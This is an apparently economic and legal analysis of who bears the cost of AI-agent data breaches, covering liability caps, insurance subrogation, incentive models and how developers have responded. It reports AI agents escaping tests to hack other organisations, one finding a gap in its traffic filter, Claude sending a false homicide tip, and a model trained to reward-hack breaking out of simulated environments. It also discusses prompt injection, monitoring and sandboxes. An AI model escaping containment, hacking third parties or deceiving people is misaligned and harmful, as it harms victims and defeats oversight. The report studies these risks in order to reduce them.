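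A lower court dismissed the insurers' claims in 2024 and again in 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court revived the contract claims in February 2026, more than five years after Blackbaud disclosed the attack. In *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc*, Seitz (2026) held only that the insurers had described a valid claim. They still have to prove it, and Blackbaud can argue that its contracts cap or exclude some of the losses.

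The insurers had paid more than $2.1 million in all, or about $22,000 per customer. Few customers would spend five years in court over that sum, but an insurer can combine many small claims into one lawsuit. The retailer's insurer might do the same if other customers of the vendor had similar breaches.

#### Someone excludes lost business

Excluding lost business from the policy costs the retailer $1.5 million if it otherwise has full cover. The insurer now pays $5.0 million − $0.5 million − $1.5 million − $0.25 million = $2.75 million. The exclusion makes no difference under the AI sublimit, because the remaining losses still far exceed $0.5 million.

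Some policies cover business lost through bad publicity. One that Coalition (2026) arranged for Barton-upon-Humber Town Council lists "reputational harm loss" separately from business interruption. The council could claim up to £250,000 for it, but only if the harm lasted longer than a 14-day waiting period. The policy's overall limit is also £250,000, so money spent on investigators could leave less for lost income.

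The retailer would also have to show how many customers left because of the breach, since sales might have fallen anyway. The insurer may have considerable control over the calculation. For example, At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Policy Form* (2023) lets the insurer assess "Public Relations Loss" at its sole discretion, as long as it acts reasonably and in good faith.

If the vendor's contract excludes lost business instead, no row changes, because the retailer still has $3.5 million of other losses, enough to use up even the $3 million cap. But if an arbitrator also excluded the $1.6 million investigation as an indirect loss, the retailer could claim only $1.9 million, and its share in the last row would rise from $1.5 million to $2.6 million.

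A retailer negotiating its contract should therefore compare the cap with the losses it can still claim. With a $0.3 million cap, it gains almost nothing by arguing over which losses are direct. But with a $3 million cap, a clause that lists investigation costs as recoverable could be worth more than $1 million.

#### The insurer recovers first

Many policies reverse the order in which the retailer and its insurer share the vendor's money. Arch Insurance's *Arch CyPro Policy* (2023) reimburses the insurer first, then the customer's retention, then any loss above the policy limit. At-Bay's form also puts the insurer first. Both subtract the cost of recovering the money before dividing it.

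With full cover, the insurer would take the vendor's entire $0.3 million and the retailer would bear $0.75 million. With the sublimit and the breach cap, the insurer would take back its $0.5 million and leave $2.5 million for the retailer, whose share of the loss would rise to $2 million. The insurer would end up paying nothing, while the retailer would still bear four times what the policy had paid out.

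Under the made-whole doctrine, which many US states follow, the insured recovers its full loss before its insurer is reimbursed. Reed Smith's *The made whole doctrine and deductibles* explains that this loss includes retentions, losses above the limit and losses outside the policy's scope. But some states let clear policy wording override the doctrine, and Connecticut's supreme court has had difficulty applying it to deductibles. The retailer might therefore recover its uninsured losses before its insurer is reimbursed in one state, but only afterwards in another.

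English law differs again, because in *Napier v Hunter* (1993) the House of Lords put losses above the policy limit first, the insurer second and the retention last. On that approach, a retailer with full cover would probably bear $0.75 million. With the AI sublimit and the breach cap, it would probably bear $1.5 million, as in the original calculation, because most of its loss is above the sublimit.

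*Policyholder Considerations for Insurance Company Subrogation* (Gold and Horkovich, 2025) describes a dispute over this order after a hacker stole $10 million from an account at the property software company RealPage. Its insurer, AIG, paid about $1 million, and law enforcement later recovered $2 million of the rest. AIG claimed half of the recovered money. The trial court rejected the claim because it read the policy's phrase "any recoveries" as limited to losses the policy covered.

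Gold and Horkovich represent policyholders and would probably favour this result, but the case shows that a broadly worded clause may not be enough for an insurer. A specimen policy from AXIS gives the insurer a right of subrogation but sets no order of payment, which leaves the question to the general law. The retailer should check this clause before it buys the policy, especially if it also has a high breach cap.

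The insurer's lawsuit could also cost the retailer money. Gold and Horkovich warn that a company facing such a suit may bring the policyholder into the case by relying on an indemnity or by arguing that the policyholder was partly at fault. The vendor could say that the retailer should have restricted the agent's access, and the retailer would then have to defend its own decisions.

### A victim with no contract

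Now suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a different company, which suffers the same $5.0 million loss, including the fine. No contract covers the intrusion, so no cap limits the victim's claim, but the victim still has to win that claim, for example in negligence.

Suppose a court accepts that the victim can recover financial loss but finds the victim 20 per cent at fault for weaknesses in its own systems. If the victim cannot recover the fine, it receives 80 per cent of the other $4.5 million, or $3.6 million. The table assumes that the victim recovers its uninsured losses before its insurer recovers anything, and it leaves out legal costs.

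| Victim's policy | Victim's share while it waits, $ million | Victim's share after the award, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| AI sublimit of $0.5 million | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| No cover | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The sublimit row applies only if the policy caps payouts for losses caused by someone else's AI as well as the victim's own. Insurance Journal reported in August 2026 that companies were still working out whether autonomous AI systems fit the usual definition of a cyber attacker.

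A fully insured victim gains only $0.25 million by winning, while its insurer receives $3.35 million, so the insurer has much more reason to sue. An uninsured victim has the most to gain, but it has to pay for the clean-up and the lawsuit before it receives anything.

Novak reported that Hugging Face's chief executive told CNN the company had about 200 people and did not necessarily have "the legal resources or the will" to sue OpenAI. A separate lawsuit over the intrusion asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Even if the suit succeeds, an order to prevent future attacks would not pay for Hugging Face's investigators or new servers.

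If the uninsured victim borrowed $5 million at 8 per cent a year while it waited to be paid, it would owe $400,000 a year in interest, or $2 million over five years. That would be more than half of the $3.6 million award, although a court might order the developer to pay some interest too.

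## What economic models predict about precautions

How the retailer's $5.0 million loss is divided also affects how much each company would spend to prevent it. A company normally buys a precaution only if it expects to save more than it spends, so it ignores losses that fall on others. Economists worked out the consequences long before AI agents existed, using examples such as cars, restaurants and nuclear power stations. Their results apply well to a retailer and its vendor, but less well to a company that a stranger's agent breaks into.

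### Who can prevent a breach most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. One way is to place the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents and skip the rest.

Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff developed the idea in 1972. They wanted a court to decide only which party was better placed to weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected loss and act on the answer, rather than do the weighing itself under Judge Learned Hand's formula. This is useful in cases about AI agents because a judge has no reliable figure for the chance of a leak, while a developer can at least test its model and a deployer can see what data its agent reaches.

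The party that can prevent a breach at the lowest cost varies by precaution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, what it may infer, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. A deployer can often restrict data and tools by changing a setting. Whether the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's complaint depends much more on the model than on these settings.

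| Precaution | Who can take it most cheaply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the records an agent can read | Deployer | It knows which records the job requires |
| Train the model to resist hidden instructions | Developer | One improvement protects every customer |
| Block suspicious outgoing links | Vendor | It controls the software around the model |
| Have a person approve risky actions | Vendor and deployer | The vendor builds the approval step and the deployer staffs it |
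| Isolate a test from the internet | Developer | Outsiders don't know about the test |

If a better filter costs $2 million to develop and 10,000 businesses use the agent, the vendor spends $200 per customer, far less than a retailer would spend building its own. But each business can limit the agent's access for less than the vendor can, because the vendor would have to study all 10,000 to learn which records each agent needs.

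### When both sides can take care

Placing the whole loss on one company can make the other careless. The economist Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident costs 100. The injurer can take care at a cost of 3 and the victim at a cost of 2:

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
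| Neither | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Victim only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Injurer only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

The total cost is lowest when both the injurer and the victim take care. If the injurer is never liable, only the victim takes care, and the total is 14. If the injurer must always compensate the victim in full, the victim has no reason to spend 2 on care, and the total is 13.

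A negligence rule can produce the best result. For example, the injurer spends 3 on precautions to avoid an expected liability of 12. The victim bears any remaining loss, so it spends 2 to reduce its expected loss from 10 to 6. Strict liability also works if careless victims lose their claim.

If the developer is the injurer and the deployer is the victim, an ordinary liability cap comes close to a rule of no liability for the injurer. The developer pays $0.3 million of a $5.0 million loss, or 6 per cent. An unlimited promise to cover every breach would create the opposite problem, because a retailer that expected full repayment would have little reason to limit its agent's access. A contract could approximate the negligence rule by lifting the cap only if the developer had skipped a named safeguard.

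Splitting every loss equally between two companies would not ensure that they take worthwhile precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $30,000 a year and reduces the expected loss by $50,000. Each company's expected loss would fall by only $25,000, so neither would buy the precaution alone. They could agree to share its cost, but only if each could check that the other had done its part.

The negligence rule also works less well when courts cannot easily check a precaution. Shavell points out that a court can judge a driver's speed but not how often the driver looks in the mirror, so drivers may neglect the mirror. Similarly, a court could establish how many records an agent could read, but would find it harder to judge whether a developer had trained its model thoroughly enough against hidden instructions. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to attend to both the agent's access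 and the model's training.

### A safeguard worth five times its cost

Suppose the developer is also the vendor and sells its agent directly to the retailer. A new safeguard would cost the developer $10,000 a year per customer and cut the yearly chance of the $5.0 million breach from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving is 1% × $5.0 million, or $50,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth its cost.

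The saving is divided in the same way as the loss. This table uses the original assumptions about the retailer's contract and insurance:

| Yearly saving from the safeguard | Developer | Retailer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 million cap, no insurance | $3,000 | $47,000 | – |
| $0.3 million cap, full cover | $3,000 | $4,500 | $42,500 |
| $3 million cap, no insurance | $30,000 | $20,000 | – |
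| $3 million cap, full cover | $30,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

If the developer installed the safeguard at its own expense, it would lose $7,000 a year with a $300,000 cap and gain $20,000 a year with a $3 million cap. It would break even with a $1 million cap, which is far more than most customers pay in fees in a year.

#### When the price corrects a low cap

A low cap does not matter much if the retailer is uninsured and can see whether the agent has the safeguard. The retailer would pay up to $47,000 a year for the safeguard, and the developer needs only another $7,000 to make providing it worthwhile, so any price between those figures leaves both better off.

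Full insurance at a flat premium can prevent this deal. The retailer still bears $0.45 million of the cost of a breach, so it would pay only $4,500 for the safeguard, $2,500 less than the developer needs. This is moral hazard in the purchase of a safer product. As with the clinic's monitoring tool, a premium discount could solve the problem. Here the discount would have to be between $2,500 and $42,500 a year.

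#### When customers cannot see the safeguard

A retailer will not pay extra for a safeguard it cannot verify. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains this with restaurants that are not liable for food poisoning. If diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, a restaurant with a cleaner kitchen cannot charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to pay for the extra cleaning, even though diners would have paid for it.

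The cap then matters a great deal, because avoiding liability is the developer's main financial reason to install the safeguard. A high cap can also help customers identify safer agents, because a developer with the safeguard can offer one for less. Raising the cap from $0.3 million to $3 million would cost that developer an expected $27,000 a year, and one without the safeguard $54,000.

Shavell suggests that customers may insist on a guarantee when they know they cannot judge a risk. An insurer's certificate or warranty could serve the same purpose, and Trout considers this one of the clearer ways insurers could improve product safety.

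### Companies that cannot pay

A higher liability cap has little effect on a vendor that could not pay it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that a party with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it has nothing more to lose. Such a party has too little reason to be careful and may also take on risky work it should have avoided.

Suppose a small vendor with $500,000 in assets agrees to a $3 million cap. The safeguard would reduce its expected payment by only $5,000 a year, half the safeguard's cost. The vendor would need $1 million in assets for its liability alone to justify the expense.

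Negligence can work better than strict liability here. Under strict liability, the safeguard halves the vendor's chance of having to pay. Under negligence, installing the safeguard removes the liability altogether if a court would treat it as reasonable care. The vendor then saves 2 per cent of its assets each year, not 1 per cent, so it would install the safeguard with only $500,000 in assets. This advantage depends on the court setting the standard correctly and the vendor knowing what it is.

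Even a larger vendor may be unable to pay if one flaw affects many customers. Suppose 40 retailers could each claim $3 million after the same failure, but their vendor has only $5 million. Installing the safeguard for all 40 would cost $400,000 a year. If it cut the chance of the shared failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the vendor would save at most $50,000, while the group's expected loss would fall by $2 million.

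Such a vendor may also choose not to buy liability insurance. If the vendor with $500,000 bought $3 million of coverage, five-sixths of its premium would go toward losses that it could not otherwise have paid. The law could require it to buy insurance. Shavell found that this leads to the right level of care if the insurer can observe the vendor's precautions and price them. If the insurer cannot, a fully insured vendor has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, which risks its own money.

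Another option is to let only companies with enough money sell agents. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this rule may exclude some worthwhile businesses. A vendor that causes an average of $100,000 in harm a year might easily afford to pay that amount but not the $5 million that one bad breach would cost.

Trout reports strong evidence from environmental liability that companies behave this way, and that compulsory insurance can improve the results. But a company that might lose everything also risks losing the money it would save by skipping a precaution, which slightly lowers the precaution's effective cost. For a breach with a 1 or 2 per cent chance, the effect is tiny, lowering the asset level at which the vendor would install the safeguard from $1 million to $990,000.

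### What happens along the supply chain

The examples so far treat each safeguard as a separate purchase. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how a developer and its customers set safety levels and prices in response to one another. One developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model for customer service. The firms bear all the costs of accidents. The companies act in this order:

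1. The developer decides how much to invest in the safety of its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much to add to the model's safety, for instance by training it further on the firm's own data.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The developer benefits from safety because a firm will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents. But the developer pays for safety before it bargains over the fee, so it cannot insist on recovering the full cost. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription. If a $10,000 safeguard saves a firm $15,000, the developer can raise its fee by only $7,500, so it does not build the safeguard.

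An uninsured retailer would have reason to adopt the safeguard despite this problem, because half of $47,000 is well above the cost. Underinvestment is more likely when the benefit only modestly exceeds the cost. Charging by use makes underinvestment worse, because higher charges reduce how much the firms use the model, which reduces what the developer earns from making it safer.

Firms can make up for some of what the developer leaves out. In Tsoy's model, each firm chooses its own investment (k) by this rule:

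k = max(0, T − n^ρ)

T is the total safety the firm wants, and n is the developer's investment. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general training data are less useful for the firm's particular job. If the firm wants 100 units of safety and the developer provides 30, the firm adds 70. If the developer provides 50 instead, the firm adds only 50, and the agent is no safer than before. Safety improves only once the developer provides more than 100.

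This assumes that the firm can replace the developer's work with its own. If the developer neglected work that the firm cannot replace, such as training the model to resist prompt injection, the agent would be less safe and the firm's costs would rise.

#### When liability returns as a higher fee

In an appendix, Tsoy considers what happens if the law makes the developer pay part of the accident costs that previously fell on firms. Safety and profits stay the same. The developer raises its fee to cover its new liability, and the firms can pay the higher fee because they now bear less of the loss.

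For example, if the safeguard is already in place, raising the retailer's cap to $3 million moves an expected $27,000 a year in losses from the retailer to the developer. The developer charges $27,000 more, so on average both end up where they started.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result that a higher cap leads the developer to install the safeguard. The results differ because Tsoy's firms know how safe the model is when they bargain, so the developer already loses revenue by making it less safe. In this version, the two sides also agree on both the fee and the firm's own precautions. Moving liability to the developer could change what the developer does when a retailer accepts standard terms without negotiating and knows little about the model.

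New liability can also change how much companies invest in safety, even when everyone is well informed. Companies invest more if better safety can greatly reduce the new cost, but if most of the cost would remain however careful they were, it mainly reduces profits and leaves them less reason to invest. A penalty for each preventable leak would therefore probably encourage more safety than a fixed charge on every use of an agent.

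The model has only one developer, but Tsoy argues that competition between several would lower their fees without changing their investment in safety, provided customers found it costly to switch.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A law that requires safety only from deployers can have an unwanted effect on developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's AI for a particular use. The two firms first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses a level of safety, and the specialist can add to it. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, while each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it contributes.

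With an equal and fixed split of revenue, their formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety required | Developer provides | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

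Without a rule, the final product reaches a safety level of 0.50. When the law requires 0.49 from the specialist, the developer can stop investing in safety because it knows the specialist will meet the requirement. The product becomes slightly less safe, and the specialist loses almost all its profit. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule has this effect whenever the two firms share revenue and their costs rise in this way.

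Safety falls only slightly here, from 0.50 to 0.49. The shift in cost is much larger and probably matters more for AI agents, because data-protection law and standard contracts both place most of the burden on deployers.

Requiring both firms to invest in safety doubles the final level of safety and raises both firms' profits. Each firm would have gained if the other had promised to invest more, but neither could trust the other to keep such a promise. The law makes the promise reliable, which could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

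In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the firms never reduces the developer's investment, although a very strict one might lead the firms not to use AI. The order of events probably explains much of the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues. In their model, the developer chooses how safe to be after securing its share of the revenue. Tsoy's developer chooses before negotiating its fee, and will earn less for less safe AI. A vendor on a long fixed-price contract looks more like the developer in Laufer and colleagues' model, and one whose customers renew every month looks more like Tsoy's.

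### Breaches that harm strangers

The models of prices and contracts fit poorly when a developer's agent breaks into a company that never bought it:

| Assumption | Why it fails for a stranger |
|---|---|
| The victim can pay for more safety | It has no dealings with the developer over the agent |
| The victim can choose a safer seller | It does not choose whose agent attacks it |
| The developer's customers bear the loss | The loss falls on someone outside the supply chain |
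| Accidents decline predictably with more safety training | An escape from a test may have a different cause, such as a badly configured network |

Shavell notes that it would be very difficult for everyone who creates a risk to contract with everyone who might suffer from it. The people in a retailer's database could not easily make such contracts either. They chose the retailer but probably know nothing about its agent. Suppose a breach costs 100,000 of them $20 each that they never recover, adding $2 million to the $5.0 million loss. Halving the risk would then save $70,000 a year, so a $60,000 safeguard would still be worth buying. But the developer, retailer and insurer together would save only $50,000, so they would leave it out.

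Tsoy's main measure of welfare omits this kind of harm. Including it does not always strengthen the case for more safety, because safer models lower the firms' costs and lead them to do more business. If accidents still happen, even at a lower rate, the extra business could offset some of the reduction in harm.

Shavell ranks strict liability above negligence, and negligence above no liability, when the victims are strangers who cannot protect themselves. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so drives too much. Similarly, a developer that took reasonable care would ignore the remaining risk to other companies when deciding how many hacking tests to run. Under strict liability, it would run only those tests whose value exceeded the harm they were likely to cause.

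The same reasoning makes higher prices useful in this case. If taxi companies must pay for injuries to pedestrians, fares rise and people take fewer taxis. A developer that passed the cost of its agent's break-ins on to customers would likewise charge prices that reflect the harm. Strict liability should still take a victim's carelessness into account, because the security of a victim such as Hugging Face can also affect the risk.

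A right to compensation encourages precautions only if victims are likely to use it. Suppose a $10,000 precaution cuts the yearly chance of an escaped agent causing the $5.0 million loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the victim would certainly sue and win $3.6 million, the precaution saves the developer an average of $36,000 a year in damages. But if the victim's chance of discovering who was responsible, suing and winning is below about 28 per cent, the precaution costs the developer more than it saves.

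The developer would also save its own clean-up costs. OpenAI's computing for the Hugging Face investigation may have been worth about $7 million, and cutting the annual chance of such a bill by one percentage point would save an expected $70,000 a year. That saving alone would justify the precaution, as long as the developer expected somebody to notice the break-in and demand an investigation.

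## How developers, customers and insurers have responded

Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent heavily on stopping the agents they test from breaking into other organisations. In that time, OpenAI and Google have also changed their terms to make customers more clearly responsible for the agents they run. The economic models would predict roughly this combination, because contracts limit what a developer owes its customers but not what it owes strangers, though it is much harder to show that liability caused either change.

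| Change in 2026 | Does it make breaches rarer or smaller? | Does it move the cost? | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security drive, April | Yes | No | More capable models and wider use of agents inside the company |
| OpenAI's isolation and monitoring, August | Yes | No | The Hugging Face intrusion and a new model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI's terms on agents, about 30 September | Only if customers take more care | Yes, to customers | Unclear |
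| OpenAI's ban on internet access in frontier training, October | Yes, during training | No | A second escape, on 20 September |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access in internal evaluations, October | Yes, during tests | No | Its models' actions on real websites |
| Google Cloud's terms on agents, October | Only if customers take more care | Yes, to customers | Unclear |
| OpenAI's outside assessors, November | Possibly | No | A public promise, a rival's programme and commitments at the White House |

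### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the July intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company also isolated risky work more strictly, cut back permanent access rights and began improving its security logs.

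The new rule for handling alerts may matter most. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had advised that a suspicious test did not need to stop. Under the August rule, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system finds something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

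If the rule works, an intrusion should last little more than an hour after the monitoring system notices it. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over three days. The rule could therefore make a breach much smaller even if it did not prevent one.

The August safeguards did not stop the next escape, on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the filter on its internet traffic and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted it had assumed this could not happen, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

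KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted frontier training only after barring internet access for it. By November the company had also set up a way to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, without waiting for a person to decide.

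OpenAI now also argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". As with a company's AI policies, a claimant could quote this safety documentation against OpenAI if it described a test as isolated and nobody had checked that it was.

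### What Anthropic changed

Most of Anthropic's security work began before the July incidents. In April 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it made these changes because it had a model valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and because the use of agents inside the company was growing. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. These measures protect customers as well as third parties, because they make it harder for an intruder to reach customer data or send it out.

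The drive missed evaluations, especially those run by other firms. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models that reached the internet did so in tests built by one outside partner, where somebody had mistakenly left the connection open. The models lacked the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

After finding these cases, Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a program that blocks an agent's escape attempts. It also asked outside testers to work without internet access by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. These requirements do not apply to customers who use Anthropic's ordinary models with the safeguards in place.

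In October, after finding that Claude had misused real websites, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's condition for restoring access is confirmation that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic informed the government agencies involved but did not publicly name the affected organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the organisations had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. But as a result, anyone else harmed by one of these incidents might not know that they had a claim.

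#### Whether better training prevents intrusions

Anthropic also tested whether flawed training makes agents more dangerous. It trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it through hacking simulations based partly on the Hugging Face intrusion. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other organisations' simulated systems. Anthropic put several of its released models through the same simulations, and none behaved as badly.

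This is good evidence that careless training can make an intrusion more likely, but weaker evidence of how much Anthropic's precautions have reduced that risk. In April the company had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks, yet its models still attacked real companies. Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to those attacks.

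#### A drawback of testing offline

Agents that handle customers' emails or search the web need an internet connection, so developers who test them only offline may learn less about how they behave online. Some breaches that would have harmed strangers during a test could then happen after release, at customers whose claims for damages the developer has capped. Anthropic acknowledges that some evaluations need internet access, and plans to work with outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeds its instructions.

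### Outside assessors

OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Safety researchers told NPR that the access was much narrower (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

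Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one assessor's terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks of access from early December and take no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limit because an agent that escapes from a test may be running on an unreleased model. But Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused.

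Assessors can prevent a breach only if they find a weakness and OpenAI repairs it. A published warning would give OpenAI another reason to make the repair, since a victim could later cite the warning in court.

Accounts of what prompted the programme differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it and that Altman's promise followed a similar one from Anthropic. OpenAI says the programme meets the commitments it made at the White House. California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, but Transluce had published the terms of its agreement three days earlier, so the lawsuit cannot have prompted that agreement, although fear of a lawsuit might have.

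### Safeguards for customers

Customers' own agents have also gained some protection, though two of the clearest examples came before the July intrusion. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox to its coding agent Claude Code, which restricts the files and network addresses the agent can reach. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to send a password to a blocked address, the sandbox should stop it even if the user notices nothing.

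In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so an attacker cannot hide stolen data in a live web request. OpenAI also put "Elevated Risk" labels on some features that connect to other systems.

A label may persuade a cautious customer to leave a feature switched off, and it gives OpenAI evidence that it warned customers who turn it on. An optional setting such as Lockdown Mode protects customers who use it but weakens the position of those who don't, because a retailer that lost data after leaving it off would have to explain why.

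Some suppliers publish "shared responsibility" documents that divide security work between themselves and their customers. Under Microsoft's guidance for AI, Microsoft secures the model and software of a finished assistant such as Copilot, while the customer manages its users and their access to data. The guidance can prevent breaches, because a clinic that assumed Microsoft would set access permissions might leave them too wide. It can also help Microsoft argue that a breach caused by wide permissions was the clinic's fault.

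### Whether people check what they approve

Many agents ask for permission before a risky step. In the earlier example, an employee at the online retailer might have seen that the agent was about to email 100,000 customer records to an unknown address and refused. If the employee had clicked "approve" without reading, the prompt would not have prevented the breach, but the vendor could use its log to show that somebody at the retailer had authorised the email.

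The employee's click to approve the action might also affect the retailer's insurance. Beazley's 2021 form covers personal data disclosures that the insured has not authorised, so an insurer could argue that the click counts as authorisation. The retailer could reply that nobody knowingly approved a leak.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But Anthropic warned that people stop paying close attention when they have to approve so many.

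Older research on software warnings supports that concern. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to an app's permission requests when installing it. In an online survey, 3 per cent of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

Warnings can work better than this. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Whether users heed a warning therefore seems to depend heavily on its design and meaning. Neither study tested AI agents, whose requests may be harder to judge because they can depend on a long series of earlier steps.

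Staff could more realistically review requests with care if agents sent fewer of them. If an agent sends 10,000 permission requests a year and each takes two minutes to check properly, the retailer needs about 333 hours of staff time. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use. The same reduction would leave the retailer with 1,600 requests and about 53 hours of work. A vendor that combines a sandbox with a few requests for unusual actions probably prevents more breaches than one that asks about everything.

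### How customers and insurers have reacted

Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders had slowed their adoption of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. In another survey, more than 90 per cent wanted insurance designed for the risks of leading AI models.

Delayed sales give developers a reason to make agents safer, whatever the courts decide. But businesses' spending on leading AI models grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025, so the delays may have cost developers little. The surveys also covered errors of every kind, not only data breaches. Trout and colleagues published their work in July 2026, too early to show how customers reacted to the Hugging Face intrusion.

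A customer could instead demand a higher liability cap. These negotiations are usually private, so it is unclear whether more customers have obtained one since July.

Insurers have done more to limit their exposure than to reward safer agents. Trout and colleagues describe the risk from agents as "largely unpriced", and some insurers have begun to exclude it from coverage. An exclusion gives the deployer a stronger reason to restrict its agent, but it does not help the deployer do so or make the model safer.

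A premium that varied with an agent's safeguards could do more, and Trout and colleagues recommend one. They also want a scoring system for agents similar to the one US insurers use to rate local fire protection. The existing discounts they report reward good cybersecurity in general. Specialist insurers demand evidence about agents, but it is too early to know whether this has reduced claims.

### What the Hugging Face intrusion cost OpenAI's reputation

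The computing for OpenAI's investigation, worth perhaps $7 million, was mainly a clean-up cost, because OpenAI would have needed to investigate even if the public had never heard of the incident. OpenAI may have lost more than that in sales. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earned a 70 per cent margin on the computing it sold. If it could have sold all of this computing to customers at that margin, it gave up about $23 million in revenue.

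OpenAI's reputation was probably worth far more than either sum, because in August the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect the share price. If the company were worth a hypothetical $500 billion, a 0.1 per cent fall would cost its owners $500 million, about 70 times the estimated cost of the investigation. Even a small risk to its reputation could therefore give OpenAI more reason to take precautions than anything Hugging Face was likely to win in court.

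It is unclear how much the intrusion reduced what investors paid, because nobody can observe what they would have paid without it. The publicity was also mixed, and many people praised OpenAI for its candour after two employees described the intrusion at a security conference.

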